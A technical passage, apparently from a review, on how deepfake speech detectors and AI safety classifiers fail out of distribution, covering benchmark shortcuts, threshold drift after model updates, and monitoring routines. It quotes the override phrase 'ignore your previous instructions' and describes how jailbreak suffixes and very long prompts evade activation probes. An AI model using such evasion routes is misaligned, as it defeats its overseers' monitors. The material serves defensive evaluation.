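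Many of the designs did worse than guessing. A detector that ignored its input would have an EER of 50%, but one version of a design called LCNN reached 91%. It scored most fakes as more genuine than most real speech, so reversing its scores would have reduced its EER to 9%. The result varied little over three training runs, which suggests that the detector relied on a consistent cue that had the opposite meaning in the new recordings.

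More training data of the same kind didn't help. The detector that did best on the online recordings had an EER of 33%, and it stayed at 33% when the ASVspoof evaluation data was added to the training set. All parts of the ASVspoof data came from one collection of studio recordings, so the added data had new attacks and speakers but the same kind of recording.

*ASVspoof 5* describes how the organisers of the fifth ASVspoof challenge replaced their source of genuine speech. The old collection had about 100 speakers recorded in an anechoic chamber, while the new one had more than 4,000 speakers recorded on many different devices. The organisers also used different speakers and attacks for training and testing, and trimmed the silence at both ends of the test recordings. AASIST and RawNet2, two baseline designs that had done well on earlier ASVspoof data, had EERs of 29.1% and 36.0% on the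 new test. These figures don't show how much of the earlier success came from shortcuts, because the attacks were also stronger and the baselines shared the earlier detectors' designs but were not the same trained models.

A direct comparison needs the same trained detector on several benchmarks. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, collected clips of 180 public figures from seven social media platforms in 14 languages, and tested eleven detectors on them. These are the EERs of five:

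| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | Online recordings of 2022 | ML-ITW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.9% | 52.1% | 41.9% |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.9% | 33.2% | 42.1% |
| ALLM4ADD | 0.4% | 27.0% | 43.7% |
| ML_SSLFG | 0.5% | 5.1% | 40.5% |
| XLSR+AASIST | 0.2% | 7.3% | 49.4% |

The last two detectors, which start from models pre-trained on large amounts of speech, did well on the 2022 recordings but little or no better than the older designs on ML-ITW. All eleven detectors had EERs between 40% and 50% on ML-ITW. Two of the eleven had already failed on ASVspoof 2019, so the new data don't explain their failures.

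Li and colleagues also trained the XLSR+AASIST design on eight different datasets. Its EER on ML-ITW ranged from 49.4% after training on ASVspoof 2019 to 27.7% after training on SpoofCeleb. The choice of training data made more difference than the choice among the eleven detectors.

### What does an EER of 0.14% show?

Commercial detectors have nearly solved ASVspoof 5. In November 2026 the company Neural Defend reported an equal error rate (EER) of 0.14% on the benchmark for its detector ARCAS 290M. The best entry in the 2024 challenge had an EER of 2.59%. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports 521 errors in 680,774 recordings and quotes EERs between 0.38% and 0.79% for four rival products.

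It is less clear what the figure predicts, because anyone can now download the ASVspoof 5 test recordings and their labels. Selvarajan and colleagues state that they did no fine-tuning for particular benchmarks, but a model's ordinary training could still have included public test data. Developers can also overfit to a test without training on it, by measuring each new version on it and keeping the ones that do best.

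Memorising one benchmark can't fully explain ARCAS's results, however. The model had an EER of 0.15% on unaltered recordings in EchoFake, whose fakes come from 11 recent voice-cloning systems. The company also reports that it ranked first among 28 systems on a leaderboard with private labels. ARCAS is evidently good at detecting unaltered recordings that are entirely synthetic.

On ML-ITW, the same frozen ARCAS model had an EER of 11.05%, about 80 times its ASVspoof 5 figure. It still did far better than the academic detectors, so platform compression hadn't destroyed all the evidence in the clips. But the model missed 21% of the fakes, and half of those had a fake score of 0.007 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering the threshold would have caught few of them without many more false alarms.

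The benchmarks also define fake speech differently. ASVspoof 5 labels genuine speech that has passed through EnCodec, a neural codec, as genuine, and the detector ARCAS accepted 99.7% of it. CodecFake+, another benchmark, labels genuine speech rebuilt by 31 neural codecs as fake, and ARCAS flagged 98.6% of it. A detector could satisfy both rules if different codecs leave different traces, or if it was trained on examples labelled under each rule. Either way, a bank can't tell from these two scores whether the detector would accept a real customer whose phone service adopts a new neural codec.

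### Changing one feature at a time

When a detector does poorly on new data, it may have depended on a shortcut, or the new recordings may have lost evidence that any detector would need. The result alone doesn't show which. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these causes by editing the test recordings. Adding silence to a fake doesn't change the traces of synthesis in the speech, so it should not affect a detector that relies on those traces.

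They trained versions of one detector on the 2019 data, either alone or with the ASVspoof 5 training data, and added four seconds of silence to the start of each test recording. Some versions also had varied training, in which the software randomly trimmed silence and added noise, echo and compression. The table gives normalised detection costs on the 2019 evaluation data. The last column follows from the relative increases they report.

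| Training | Original recordings | With added silence |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 data | 0.004 | about 0.26 |
| 2019 data, varied | 0.20 | about 0.18 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data | 0.006 | about 0.10 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data, varied | 0.26 | about 0.52 |

Adding silence multiplied the first version's cost by more than 60 and hardly affected the second's. Rubio and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't stop a detector from using a shortcut if the new data contain it too. ASVspoof 5's training recordings do contain it, because the organisers trimmed silence only from the test recordings. The third version's cost still rose about sixteenfold, which supports their conclusion, but that version also had the lowest cost of all with the silence added. Varied training greatly increased the cost on the original recordings, and it didn't protect the fourth version against silence. A detector that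 uses a shortcut can still be the better one if it has also learned something else.

These costs are measured at a fixed threshold, so they can rise because the detector ranks recordings less accurately or merely because its scores shift. Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) report an example of each in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* They edited how a detector with an EER of 4.1% internally represented the ASVspoof 5 recordings. When they made the silences resemble average genuine silence, the detector accepted 99.99% of fakes at its old threshold, but its EER rose only to 5.1%, so its ranking was largely intact. When they instead smoothed over the loudest speech sounds, the EER rose to 17.8%, an increase that changing the threshold could not reverse.

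The experiment also tested three researchers' explanation of what the detectors rely on. They had spent about 40 hours examining which moments in 100 recordings most affected the scores of three detectors. They judged that this detector depended mainly on silence and background sound, and that another depended on individual speech sounds. But smoothing the loudest speech sounds made the first detector much less accurate and barely changed the other's EER, from 5.3% to 5.2%. Staněk and colleagues suggest that the first detector registered the smoothing itself as unnatural, and that the other could use the remaining sounds. Both explanations are possible, but the results only partly support the researchers' descriptions.

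An edit to the recordings that hurts every detector is more likely to have removed useful evidence than to have exposed a shortcut. Cutting all frequencies below 2,000 hertz made every version that Rubio and colleagues tested perform worse. Telephone compression also affected differently trained versions to a similar degree.

### The same faults in safety classifiers

A safety classifier can mistake a word for a sign of danger as easily as a spoofing detector mistakes a short silence for a sign of fake speech. If nearly every training prompt containing "ignore your previous instructions" is an attack, a classifier can score well by detecting the phrase, but it will also flag a teacher who asks why the phrase works. WildGuard made this kind of error when it confidently flagged a harmless prompt containing phrases typical of attacks, though one example doesn't show how common the error is.

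The jailbreak study by Tehabsim and colleagues includes a test similar to Rubio's edits. When machine-optimised suffixes were added to the same harmful requests, MTK, the detector that compares activations, missed nearly all of them. MTK failed largely because of its threshold, but the linear probe could hardly rank these prompts above harmless ones. The suffixes were designed to defeat the chat model, and attackers who optimise against the detector itself are a harder problem.

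Tests on datasets left out of training are the nearest equivalent to ML-ITW. Lek and colleagues tested their guard model this way, and its calibration varied widely between datasets, though calibration error doesn't show whether the ranking failed. Their comparison with rival models is fair only if the datasets were new to every model, and a dataset left out of one model's training may have been used to train another.

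The 2021 deepfake track suggests a fault that safety developers could easily overlook. If a benchmark takes its harmful prompts from hired attackers and its harmless ones from WildChat, a classifier can score well by distinguishing hired attackers from ordinary users. Testing the classifier on harmless conversations from a different service might expose this, but testing it on new attacks by the same people would not.

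### Tests that expose shortcuts

The simplest test is to repeat the silence experiment on text. A developer trains a tiny classifier on prompt length alone, then on language, punctuation or a short list of alarming words. If any of these gives an EER far below 50%, that feature partly reveals the benchmark's labels. *STOPA* (2025), which presents a collection of fake speech, reports checks for differences in silence, peak loudness, duration and energy.

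Each source should supply both harmful and harmless examples, or the classifier can infer the label from the source. The developer then leaves one source out of training, tests on it, and repeats this for every source. The developer can also pair the harmful examples from each source with the harmless examples from every other source, as the ASVspoof organisers did with speech. This shows whether the harmful or the harmless examples cause a failure.

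Test data can also overlap with pre-training data. The ASVspoof 5 organisers removed test speakers who also appear in LibriSpeech, a public speech collection that teams' pre-trained models might have been trained on. Guard models usually start from language models trained on large amounts of web text, which may include public safety benchmarks. A search for exact copies won't find paraphrases, so it is safer to test on prompts written after the developer froze the model.

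A developer can measure the effect of a trigger phrase by writing pairs of harmless prompts, one with the phrase and one without, and comparing the false-flag rates. The reverse test removes the alarming words from a harmful request while keeping the request harmful. Text is harder to edit than sound because changing one word can change whether a request is harmful, so someone has to check the label of every edited prompt.

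New test cases should come from real use where possible. In 2021 the ASVspoof organisers also included a hidden set of simulated replay attacks to test whether simulation could replace recordings made in real rooms. It could not. Four of the ten best systems had detection costs above 0.99 on the simulated data, practically the same as having no countermeasure. Prompts that a language model writes to imitate users may be just as unrepresentative.

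New data can introduce new clues to which clips are fake. In ML-ITW, Li and colleagues matched genuine and fake clips by speaker but not by platform, and fakes make up 86% of the clips from Douyin but 8% of those from YouTube. Flagging every clip from Douyin, Rednote, TikTok and Facebook, without listening to any of them, would catch 63% of the fakes and wrongly flag 27% of the genuine clips. Ranking clips by platform alone gives an EER of about 32%, lower than that of any of the eleven detectors tested. Those detectors had no chance to learn this pattern, but a detector trained on ML-ITW could learn it by recognising each platform's compression.

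## Does a threshold set in the laboratory hold in service?

Even a detector that doesn't rely on shortcuts can make many more errors on new data, because its scores shift while its threshold stays fixed. An evaluator who looks only at AUROC or the EER won't notice the increase.

Suppose a classifier's scores follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless inputs and 4 for harmful ones. The developer sets the threshold at 3.09, for a false-flag rate of 0.1%. A software update then adds the same constant to every score.

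| Added to every score | AUROC | False-flag rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.998 | 0.017% | 34% |
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.10% | 18% |
| +0.5 | 0.998 | 0.48% | 8% |
| +1 | 0.998 | 1.8% | 3% |

Adding the same number to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on which of two exchanges scores higher. But adding 1 multiplies the false flags by 18. At β = 99, it also raises the normalised cost from 0.28 to 1.84, which makes a good classifier worse than none. The false-flag rate grows by a larger factor at stricter thresholds, because a bell curve falls proportionally faster further into its tail. The same shift would multiply a false-flag rate of 5% by only about five.

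A downward shift in scores is easier to overlook. Subtracting 0.5 from every score removes five sixths of the false flags, which users will welcome, but nearly doubles the miss rate.

### Easy recordings, bad decisions

Brümmer and colleagues tested one speaker verifier on three datasets. If a verifier is perfectly calibrated, the share of trials it gets wrong can't exceed its equal error rate (EER), whatever the prior. It also can't exceed the prior, because rejecting everyone would get only that share wrong. On two of the datasets, the verifier's share of errors was somewhat above the EER but not above the prior.

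The third dataset contained very clean speech with voices that were unusually easy to tell apart, so the verifier's EER was only about 0.1%. With good calibration, it would have made at most one error in 1,000 trials. Its actual error rate was far higher, and at some priors a user would have made fewer errors by ignoring the recordings, because a given score no longer indicated the same strength of evidence as it had on the calibration data.

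A newer verifier was much better calibrated on all three datasets. According to *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021), the verifier's calibration adapts to recording conditions, so users don't need matching data to set a threshold for each new use. Its developers also trained it on more varied speech, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the data and how much from the design.

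Participants in NIST's 2024 evaluation had to handle changes in language and recording source within a trial, and NIST supplied only 20 development speakers. *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, by Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, compares several ways of calibrating one system on those speakers.

| Scores used for calibration | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers the system had already adapted to | 0.379 | 1.04 |
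| Speakers held out from the adaptation | 0.374 | 0.395 |
| A mixture of both | 0.377 | 0.457 |

The minimum cost hardly changes, so the ranking was not the problem. After adapting to the 20 speakers, the system had an EER of 2.6% on them, compared with 4.3% in the real test. Calibrating on these unrealistically good scores made the system slightly worse than no system at all. For the second row, the team adapted the system to half of the speakers, scored the other half, and then swapped the halves. During the evaluation, the team didn't know which method would work, and they submitted the mixture.

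Their calibration also added one correction if the two recordings came from different sources and another if the languages differed. These corrections reduced the actual cost by 2% to 13%. A difference in source raised the cost more than a difference in language. The team's best combination of systems had an actual cost of 0.27 when the sources matched and 0.39 when they didn't, compared with 0.31 when the languages matched and 0.35 when they didn't.

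In *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24*, Cumani, Silnova and colleagues (2025) also calibrated separately for each combination of sources. For one of their systems, this lowered even the minimum cost, from 0.606 to 0.572. Separate corrections can do this because they bring the groups' scores into line with one another, whereas adding the same constant to every score leaves the minimum unchanged. A newer relative of Z-norm, the usual way to correct for differences between speakers, raised the cost to 0.720. The team suspected that they had too few matching speakers for it. Because they fitted their source corrections on data from 2021, when the languages were different, they also had to recalibrate on the 2024 development speakers. Their final system for the main condition had an actual cost of 0.530, close to its minimum of 0.514.

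Correcting for more conditions does not always improve calibration. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022) reports that audio systems achieved good calibration despite similar changes, but one team did so only after simplifying its corrections. *The HCCL System for the NIST SRE21* (2022) describes how the team first calibrated by language, gender, source and duration, and overfitted the development data. The corrections for gender failed because that data contained too few trials with men, and calibrating by source alone worked best.

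A safety developer could likewise set separate thresholds for a few features that software can measure reliably, such as language and input length. But each threshold would need its own large set of harmless conversations.

Another option is to recognise when a score can't be trusted. *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition* describes a system that calibrates each trial on recordings made in similar conditions, and makes no decision when it finds too few of them. A chat service could send unfamiliar inputs to a slower check. It couldn't let them through unchecked, because attackers would then make their requests look unfamiliar.

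### Curated prompts and real users

Developers often set thresholds using harmless prompts from curated collections, which are tidier than what people type into a chatbot. Tehabsim and colleagues measured the effect of this difference on their four jailbreak detectors and the perplexity filter. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied it to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users.

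MTK, the detector that compares activations, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chat model. Other detectors also flagged too many harmless prompts. On WildChat, with thresholds set on Dolly, the false positive rate exceeded the 5% target in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. Removing the WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

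Only ten of 200 prompts score above the threshold, which makes it imprecise, so some of the excess could have been chance. To check, Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if the real prompts had been interchangeable with the Dolly prompts, the false-flag rate would have stayed below about 9% in 95% of cases. Most combinations exceeded that limit, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, MTK flagged fewer harmless prompts than it did with the Dolly threshold. The excess therefore came mainly from the kind of prompt used to set the threshold, not the number.

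MTK and the linear probe exceeded the target partly because of a mistake like the one with the 20 speakers. Both detectors had other Dolly prompts among their examples of harmless text, so they scored new Dolly prompts as especially harmless and the threshold came out too low. This can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity filter uses no such examples and also exceeded the target on every model.

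A threshold that is too low also makes a detector look better at catching attacks. These are the results for Llama-3:

| Detector | False flags on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks detected, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| GradSafe | 11.0% | 85.6% | 64.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 12.2% | 28.6% | 23.3% |
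| HiddenDetect | 6.8% | 13.1% | 8.5% |

A developer who tested MTK only on Dolly would have reported a detection rate of 93% at a false-flag rate of 5%. With real users, the developer could have achieved either rate but not both. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly, so real conversations from another service are a better starting point for setting one than curated conversations.

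### An update to the model underneath

A probe is especially vulnerable to updates because its weights were trained on the old model's activations, which an update changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on public models of up to 9 billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced each model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold.

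The 18 tests covered 16 updates. In the first nine, nearly all the updates turned a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, and the false-flag rate at least doubled in eight tests. In the other nine, most of the updates changed a model that was already an assistant, and the rate at least doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

| Update | False-flag rate | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
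|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, text predictor to assistant | 1.01% to 15.12% | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B assistant, version 0.1 to 0.2 | Fell to about a twentieth | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The first update would have drawn widespread complaints from users. The second would have pleased them, even though the probe's miss rate rose from 26% to 63%. In all 18 tests, AUROC stayed within limits taken from an earlier study of ageing probes.

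The second nine tests are the better guide to a commercial service, because a company is unlikely to replace a text predictor with an assistant and keep the old probe. Three of the nine thresholds still failed in those tests. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups of tests, so the difference in results may not come from the kind of update. None of the tests involved a large commercial model, and large companies may retrain their probes with every release.

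Even a small update to a model can push a probe's false-flag rate above its target. In one model, after 25 steps of fine-tuning on a safety dataset, the rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times the target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Shire and Kim ran each kind of training only once, but training that makes a model more cautious could plausibly move harmless prompts towards what the probe has learned to treat as harmful.

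### Checking without new labels

Shire and Kim propose a check that needs only the harmless prompts that set the threshold. The developer runs them through the updated model and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the probe's scores before and after. With T as the threshold, and Q(x) as the share of a bell curve that lies more than x standard deviations above its mean:

estimated change = Q((T − new mean) / new standard deviation) / Q((T − old mean) / old standard deviation)

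The check raises an alarm if the result is 2 or more, or 0.5 or less. Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with T at 2.33, for a false-flag rate of 1%. If the update raises the mean to 0.4 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the estimated rate is 5.4% and the alarm goes off. The higher mean alone would have given 2.7%. The spread also mattered in the real updates. In the first group of tests, where the false-flag rate had clearly moved, the change in mean alone accounted for the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 27% of cases, compared with 86% for mean and spread together.

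Across 156 combinations of update and layer, the check detected 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. The AUROC check detected 2%. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the formula, detecting 94% and clearing 89%. A general statistical test for any change in the scores detected 97%, but it also flagged almost half of the cases that needed no action.

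If the false-flag rate has moved, the developer can set a new threshold that flags the 1% of stored prompts with the highest new scores. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false-flag rate back to within 2% of its target. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore detection, however. After the Mistral update that had raised false flags to 15%, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. Anyone who can alter the stored prompts can also move the threshold, so the prompts need as much protection as the classifier.

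A service can also adjust the threshold without the stored prompts, by raising or lowering it until the probe flags the same share of live traffic as before. In Shire and Kim's tests, this worked while the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When that share rose to 5%, the threshold rose too, and the probes detected only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. A service that used this method would therefore miss a larger share of harmful prompts when attacks increased.

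### Prompts of a million tokens

Inputs in service can also be longer than the ones used to set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on short prompts because training on long ones was expensive. They chose the thresholds on short prompts too, weighting a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. They then hid requests for help with cyberattacks in very long prompts full of code. Their harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

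| Probe | False flags, short / long | Misses, short / long |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 1.05% / 0.5% | 13.7% / 99.1% |
| Attention, weighted average | 0.3% / 0.0% | 10.0% / 87.9% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 1.1% / 82.1% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 0.7% / 1.2% | 8.6% / 3.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% / 1.2% | 9.4% / 1.3% |

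Averaging token scores fails because it dilutes the harmful request. A request of 100 tokens makes up a tenth of a 1,000-token prompt, but only one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the highest token score instead produces more false flags on longer prompts, because each extra token is another chance of an accidental high score. If one token in ten million triggered a false flag, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.01% chance of being flagged, and one of 900,000 tokens about a 9% chance.

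Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests a probe that averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which limits both faults. Training on long prompts reduced misses further but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, so changes other than length mattered too.

These error rates were measured at fixed thresholds, so they don't show whether a separate threshold for long prompts would have been enough. For the averaging probes, it probably wouldn't have been. In a long prompt, a short request changes the average less than the ordinary differences between one body of code and another do, so the probes also rank prompts less accurately.

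Kramár and colleagues combined all their tests into one weighted error. The attention probe's error was 3.5%, slightly better than the 3.7% of a small language model used as a classifier, even though the probe had missed 88% of the long attacks. Misses carried little weight in the total, so the overall score would have given little warning of this failure.

### A monitoring routine

False flags can increase because the software has changed or because the users have. Running old prompts through the new software reveals the first, and running new traffic through unchanged software reveals the second. A developer can combine these comparisons in a routine:

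1. Before launch, set the threshold on recent harmless conversations from the service itself, or from the most similar service available. Store them with their scores.
2. After every change to the model, the classifier or the format of the prompts, run the stored conversations again. Set a new threshold if the false-flag rate has moved too far.
3. After every change, also run a labelled set of harmful prompts and compare the miss rate for each attack family.
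4. Count flags every day by language, input length and product, and investigate falls as well as rises.
5. Have reviewers label a random sample of the flags. If flags double and the share of correct ones holds steady, harmful traffic has probably increased. If that share halves, the extra flags are probably false.
6. Replace part of the stored set every few months, because users change.

The stored set must be large enough for the target error rate. Shire and Kim used 1,000 to 5,000 prompts for a target of 1%. At 0.05%, a thousand prompts produce on average one false flag every two runs, which is too few to measure the rate by counting. The formula still gives an estimate, but only by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve more than three standard deviations from the mean. With 60,000 stored conversations, a doubling of the false-flag rate would produce about 60 flags instead of 30.

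The third step is necessary because a change can improve detection of one attack family and worsen detection of another without affecting false flags. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples in MTK's reference set with prompts resembling SAA, the jailbreak with machine-optimised suffixes, and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 44% to 32%, and detection of the other families fell from 47% to 10%.

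Even a service that follows the whole routine can overlook a rising miss rate. Suppose it handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, with a false-flag rate of 0.05% and a miss rate of 10%. It flags about 590 conversations, 90 of them correctly. If attackers find a method that raises the miss rate to 50%, the daily count falls to about 550. Chance alone makes the count vary by about 24 flags from day to day. The fall would be clear over a month, but a drop in the false-flag rate from 0.050% to 0.046% would produce the same fall.

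Reviewing a random sample of the conversations that the classifier let through doesn't help much either. If the classifier misses half of the harmful conversations, one in 20,000 of those it lets through is harmful, so reviewers who read 10,000 would most likely find none. They would find more by reading conversations that scored just below the threshold, but a successful attack may score far below it. Half of the fakes that ARCAS missed scored far below its threshold.

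The developer therefore has to test for misses deliberately. For each of three categories, Shire and Kim kept 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts, which they call canaries, and ran them after each update. In a simulation of updates tampered with to hide one category, the canaries exposed every serious loss of detection at the stronger of two settings, including three that the check on harmless prompts had missed. They were less reliable for measuring the size of the loss, coming within a factor of 1.5 in only five of nine cases. Shire and Kim designed the canary check after seeing the results of the tampering, and no attacker tried to get around it. Canaries cover only attacks the developer already knows, so people hired to find new attacks need to add to the set regularly.

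## How should a chain of classifiers be scored?

Detectors often work in chains. A bank runs a countermeasure and a speaker verifier on the same call, and Anthropic runs a screen that uses little compute in front of a classifier that uses more. The chain's error rates depend on the error rates of its parts, how it combines the parts, and whether they fail on the same inputs.

### Three kinds of caller

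A voice system under attack handles three classes of caller: the right speaker, another speaker, and a fake. It should accept only the right speaker, but the verifier accepts many fakes and the countermeasure doesn't distinguish between speakers.

The ASVspoof challenges of 2015 and 2017 scored countermeasures alone, by EER. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *t-DCF*, explain that this made it easy for researchers outside speaker recognition to take part, but a countermeasure with a lower EER doesn't necessarily give a bank a more reliable system. If a fake sounds nothing like the victim, the verifier will reject it anyway, so a countermeasure that accepts it does no harm. But if a countermeasure rejects a genuine customer, the verifier can't correct the error.

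Their tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) extends the two-class detection cost to the whole system. If the countermeasure runs first, four things can go wrong:

- The countermeasure rejects the right speaker.
- The countermeasure passes the right speaker, but the verifier rejects them.
- The countermeasure passes another speaker, and the verifier accepts them.
- The countermeasure passes a fake, and the verifier accepts it.

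The formula needs five error rates. R is the share of genuine speech that the countermeasure rejects, and F is the share of fakes that it passes. The verifier rejects a share V of right speakers and accepts a share A of other speakers and a share S of fakes. Then:

t-DCF = cost of rejecting the right speaker × share of right speakers × [R + (1 − R) × V]
+ cost of accepting another speaker × share of other speakers × (1 − R) × A
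+ cost of accepting a fake × share of fakes × F × S

This simpler version comes from *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020). The 2018 version gave each detector its own costs, even though a rejected customer is equally inconvenienced whichever detector rejected them.

Suppose a verifier rejects 2% of correct speakers and accepts 1% of other speakers and 60% of fakes. A countermeasure rejects 3% of genuine speech and passes 10% of fakes. Wrongly accepting a caller is ten times as bad as rejecting a customer, and 1% of callers with genuine speech are not who they claim to be. The table gives rounded results for 10,000 calls.

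| | 1% fakes, verifier alone | 1% fakes, with countermeasure | 0.1% fakes, verifier alone | 0.1% fakes, with countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right speakers rejected | 196 | 484 | 198 | 489 |
| Other speakers accepted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fakes accepted | 60 | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Total cost | 806 | 554 | 268 | 504 |

In both cases, the countermeasure stops nine tenths of the fakes that would otherwise have got through. But when fakes are rare, it nearly doubles the total cost, because it rejects almost 300 more customers to stop about five fakes.

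With the verifier fixed, the t-DCF is a constant plus a weighted sum of two error rates: the share of genuine speech the countermeasure rejects (R) and the share of fakes it passes (F). For 1% fakes in this example, it is 0.021 + 0.96 × R + 0.06 × F. The constant is the t-DCF of a perfect countermeasure. Rejecting one more percentage point of genuine speech raises the t-DCF as much as passing 16 more percentage points of fakes, so this countermeasure needs a much more lenient threshold.

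### How the rankings changed

Kinnunen and colleagues recalculated the results of the ten best entries from each of the first two challenges. They paired all the countermeasures with the same type of verifier and gave each countermeasure its best threshold, assuming that fakes made up 0.1%, 1% or 5% of trials. These are the ranks of some of the entries:

| Entry | EER | Rank by EER | Rank with 0.1% fakes | Rank with 1% fakes | Rank with 5% fakes |
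|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, A | 1.57% | 1 | 6 (tied) | 4 | 3 |
| 2015, B | 2.55% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2015, J | 7.83% | 10 | 4 (tied) | 6 | 7 |
| 2017, S01 | 6.92% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2017, S02 | 12.41% | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 2017, S06 | 17.96% | 6 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

With 1% fakes, S02 achieved only 4% of the saving that a perfect countermeasure would have brought, and S06 achieved 20%. With 5% fakes, S02 achieved 59% and S06 44%. A bank would therefore need to know roughly how often it is attacked before choosing between them.

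Some changes in rank mean little. With 0.1% fakes, the costs of the ten entries from 2015 were all between 0.1661 and 0.1670, compared with 0.1709 for no countermeasure. The verifier's own errors accounted for nearly all of the cost.

The organisers adopted the t-DCF for the next challenge but kept the EER as a secondary measure, because detecting fake audio also matters where nobody is verifying a speaker (*ASVspoof 2019*, 2019). Some of the same researchers later proposed a version of the EER for chains (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, *t-EER*, 2023). It uses the pair of thresholds at which the system rejects right speakers, accepts other speakers and accepts fakes at the same rate. This measure has the same strengths and weaknesses as the ordinary EER.

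A chain also has more than one threshold that can be set badly. In 2020 Kinnunen and colleagues tested one of the best countermeasures from the 2019 challenge. With the verifier at its EER threshold, the normalised cost of the pair was 0.092. Choosing the verifier's threshold to minimise its own expected cost reduced this to 0.037. Both results used the countermeasure threshold that worked best on the test data. When the researchers set that threshold on development data instead, the cost rose to 0.326.

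### Multiplying error rates

The t-DCF multiplies the error rates of the two detectors, which is correct only if their errors are independent within each class. In the invented example, the countermeasure passes 10% of fakes and the verifier accepts 60%, so the calculated share that gets through both is 6%. But if the fakes that the countermeasure passes are the most polished, the verifier may accept all of them, in which case 10% get through.

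Kinnunen and colleagues defend the independence assumption because the two detectors perform different tasks and usually have different training speakers, acoustic features and developers. They concede that some dependence will remain when both detectors process the same recordings. Their main reason is practical, since multiplying the detectors' error rates lets the organisers supply the verifier's error rates while each team supplies only countermeasure scores.

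*a-DCF* (Shim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for this assumption. Its architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF) treats the whole system as one detector with one score, and counts how often it rejects the right speaker, accepts a different speaker or accepts a fake. These counts already include the effects of any dependence between the parts. The a-DCF can also score systems that the t-DCF can't, such as a single neural network that both verifies speakers and detects fakes.

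The fifth ASVspoof challenge used the a-DCF for its combined track. It assumed 94.05% right speakers, 0.95% other speakers and 5% fakes, with a cost of 1 for rejecting the right speaker and 10 for accepting anyone else. Accepting everyone is the cheapest policy that ignores the recordings, and dividing by its cost gives:

a-DCF = 1.58 × share of right speakers rejected + 0.16 × share of other speakers accepted + 0.84 × share of fakes accepted

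Researchers still use these values, for example in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026).

*ASVspoof 5* shows that a system's ranking can depend on the measure. Among the six open-condition entries with both an a-DCF and a t-DCF, team T23 had the best t-DCF but the fifth-best a-DCF. The t-DCF measured each team's countermeasure paired with the organisers' verifier, whereas the a-DCF measured the system the team had built. One of the organisers' baselines had a detection cost of 0.681, compared with 0.687 for the same verifier without a working countermeasure, so the countermeasure barely helped.

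The way a system combines its detectors can matter as much as the detectors themselves. Shim and colleagues ran a verifier first and passed the callers it accepted to a countermeasure. Raising the verifier's threshold from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced the a-DCF from 0.155 to 0.022, with the countermeasure at its best threshold both times. At the lower threshold, the verifier accepted many people other than the target speaker, and the countermeasure couldn't reject them because their speech was genuine.

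Two separate thresholds aren't the best possible rule anyway. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, set out the optimal rule for three classes. Let L be the likelihood ratio for the right speaker against another speaker, and G the ratio for the right speaker against a fake. With ASVspoof 5's priors and costs, the system should accept a caller if:

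0.10 / L + 0.53 / G < 1

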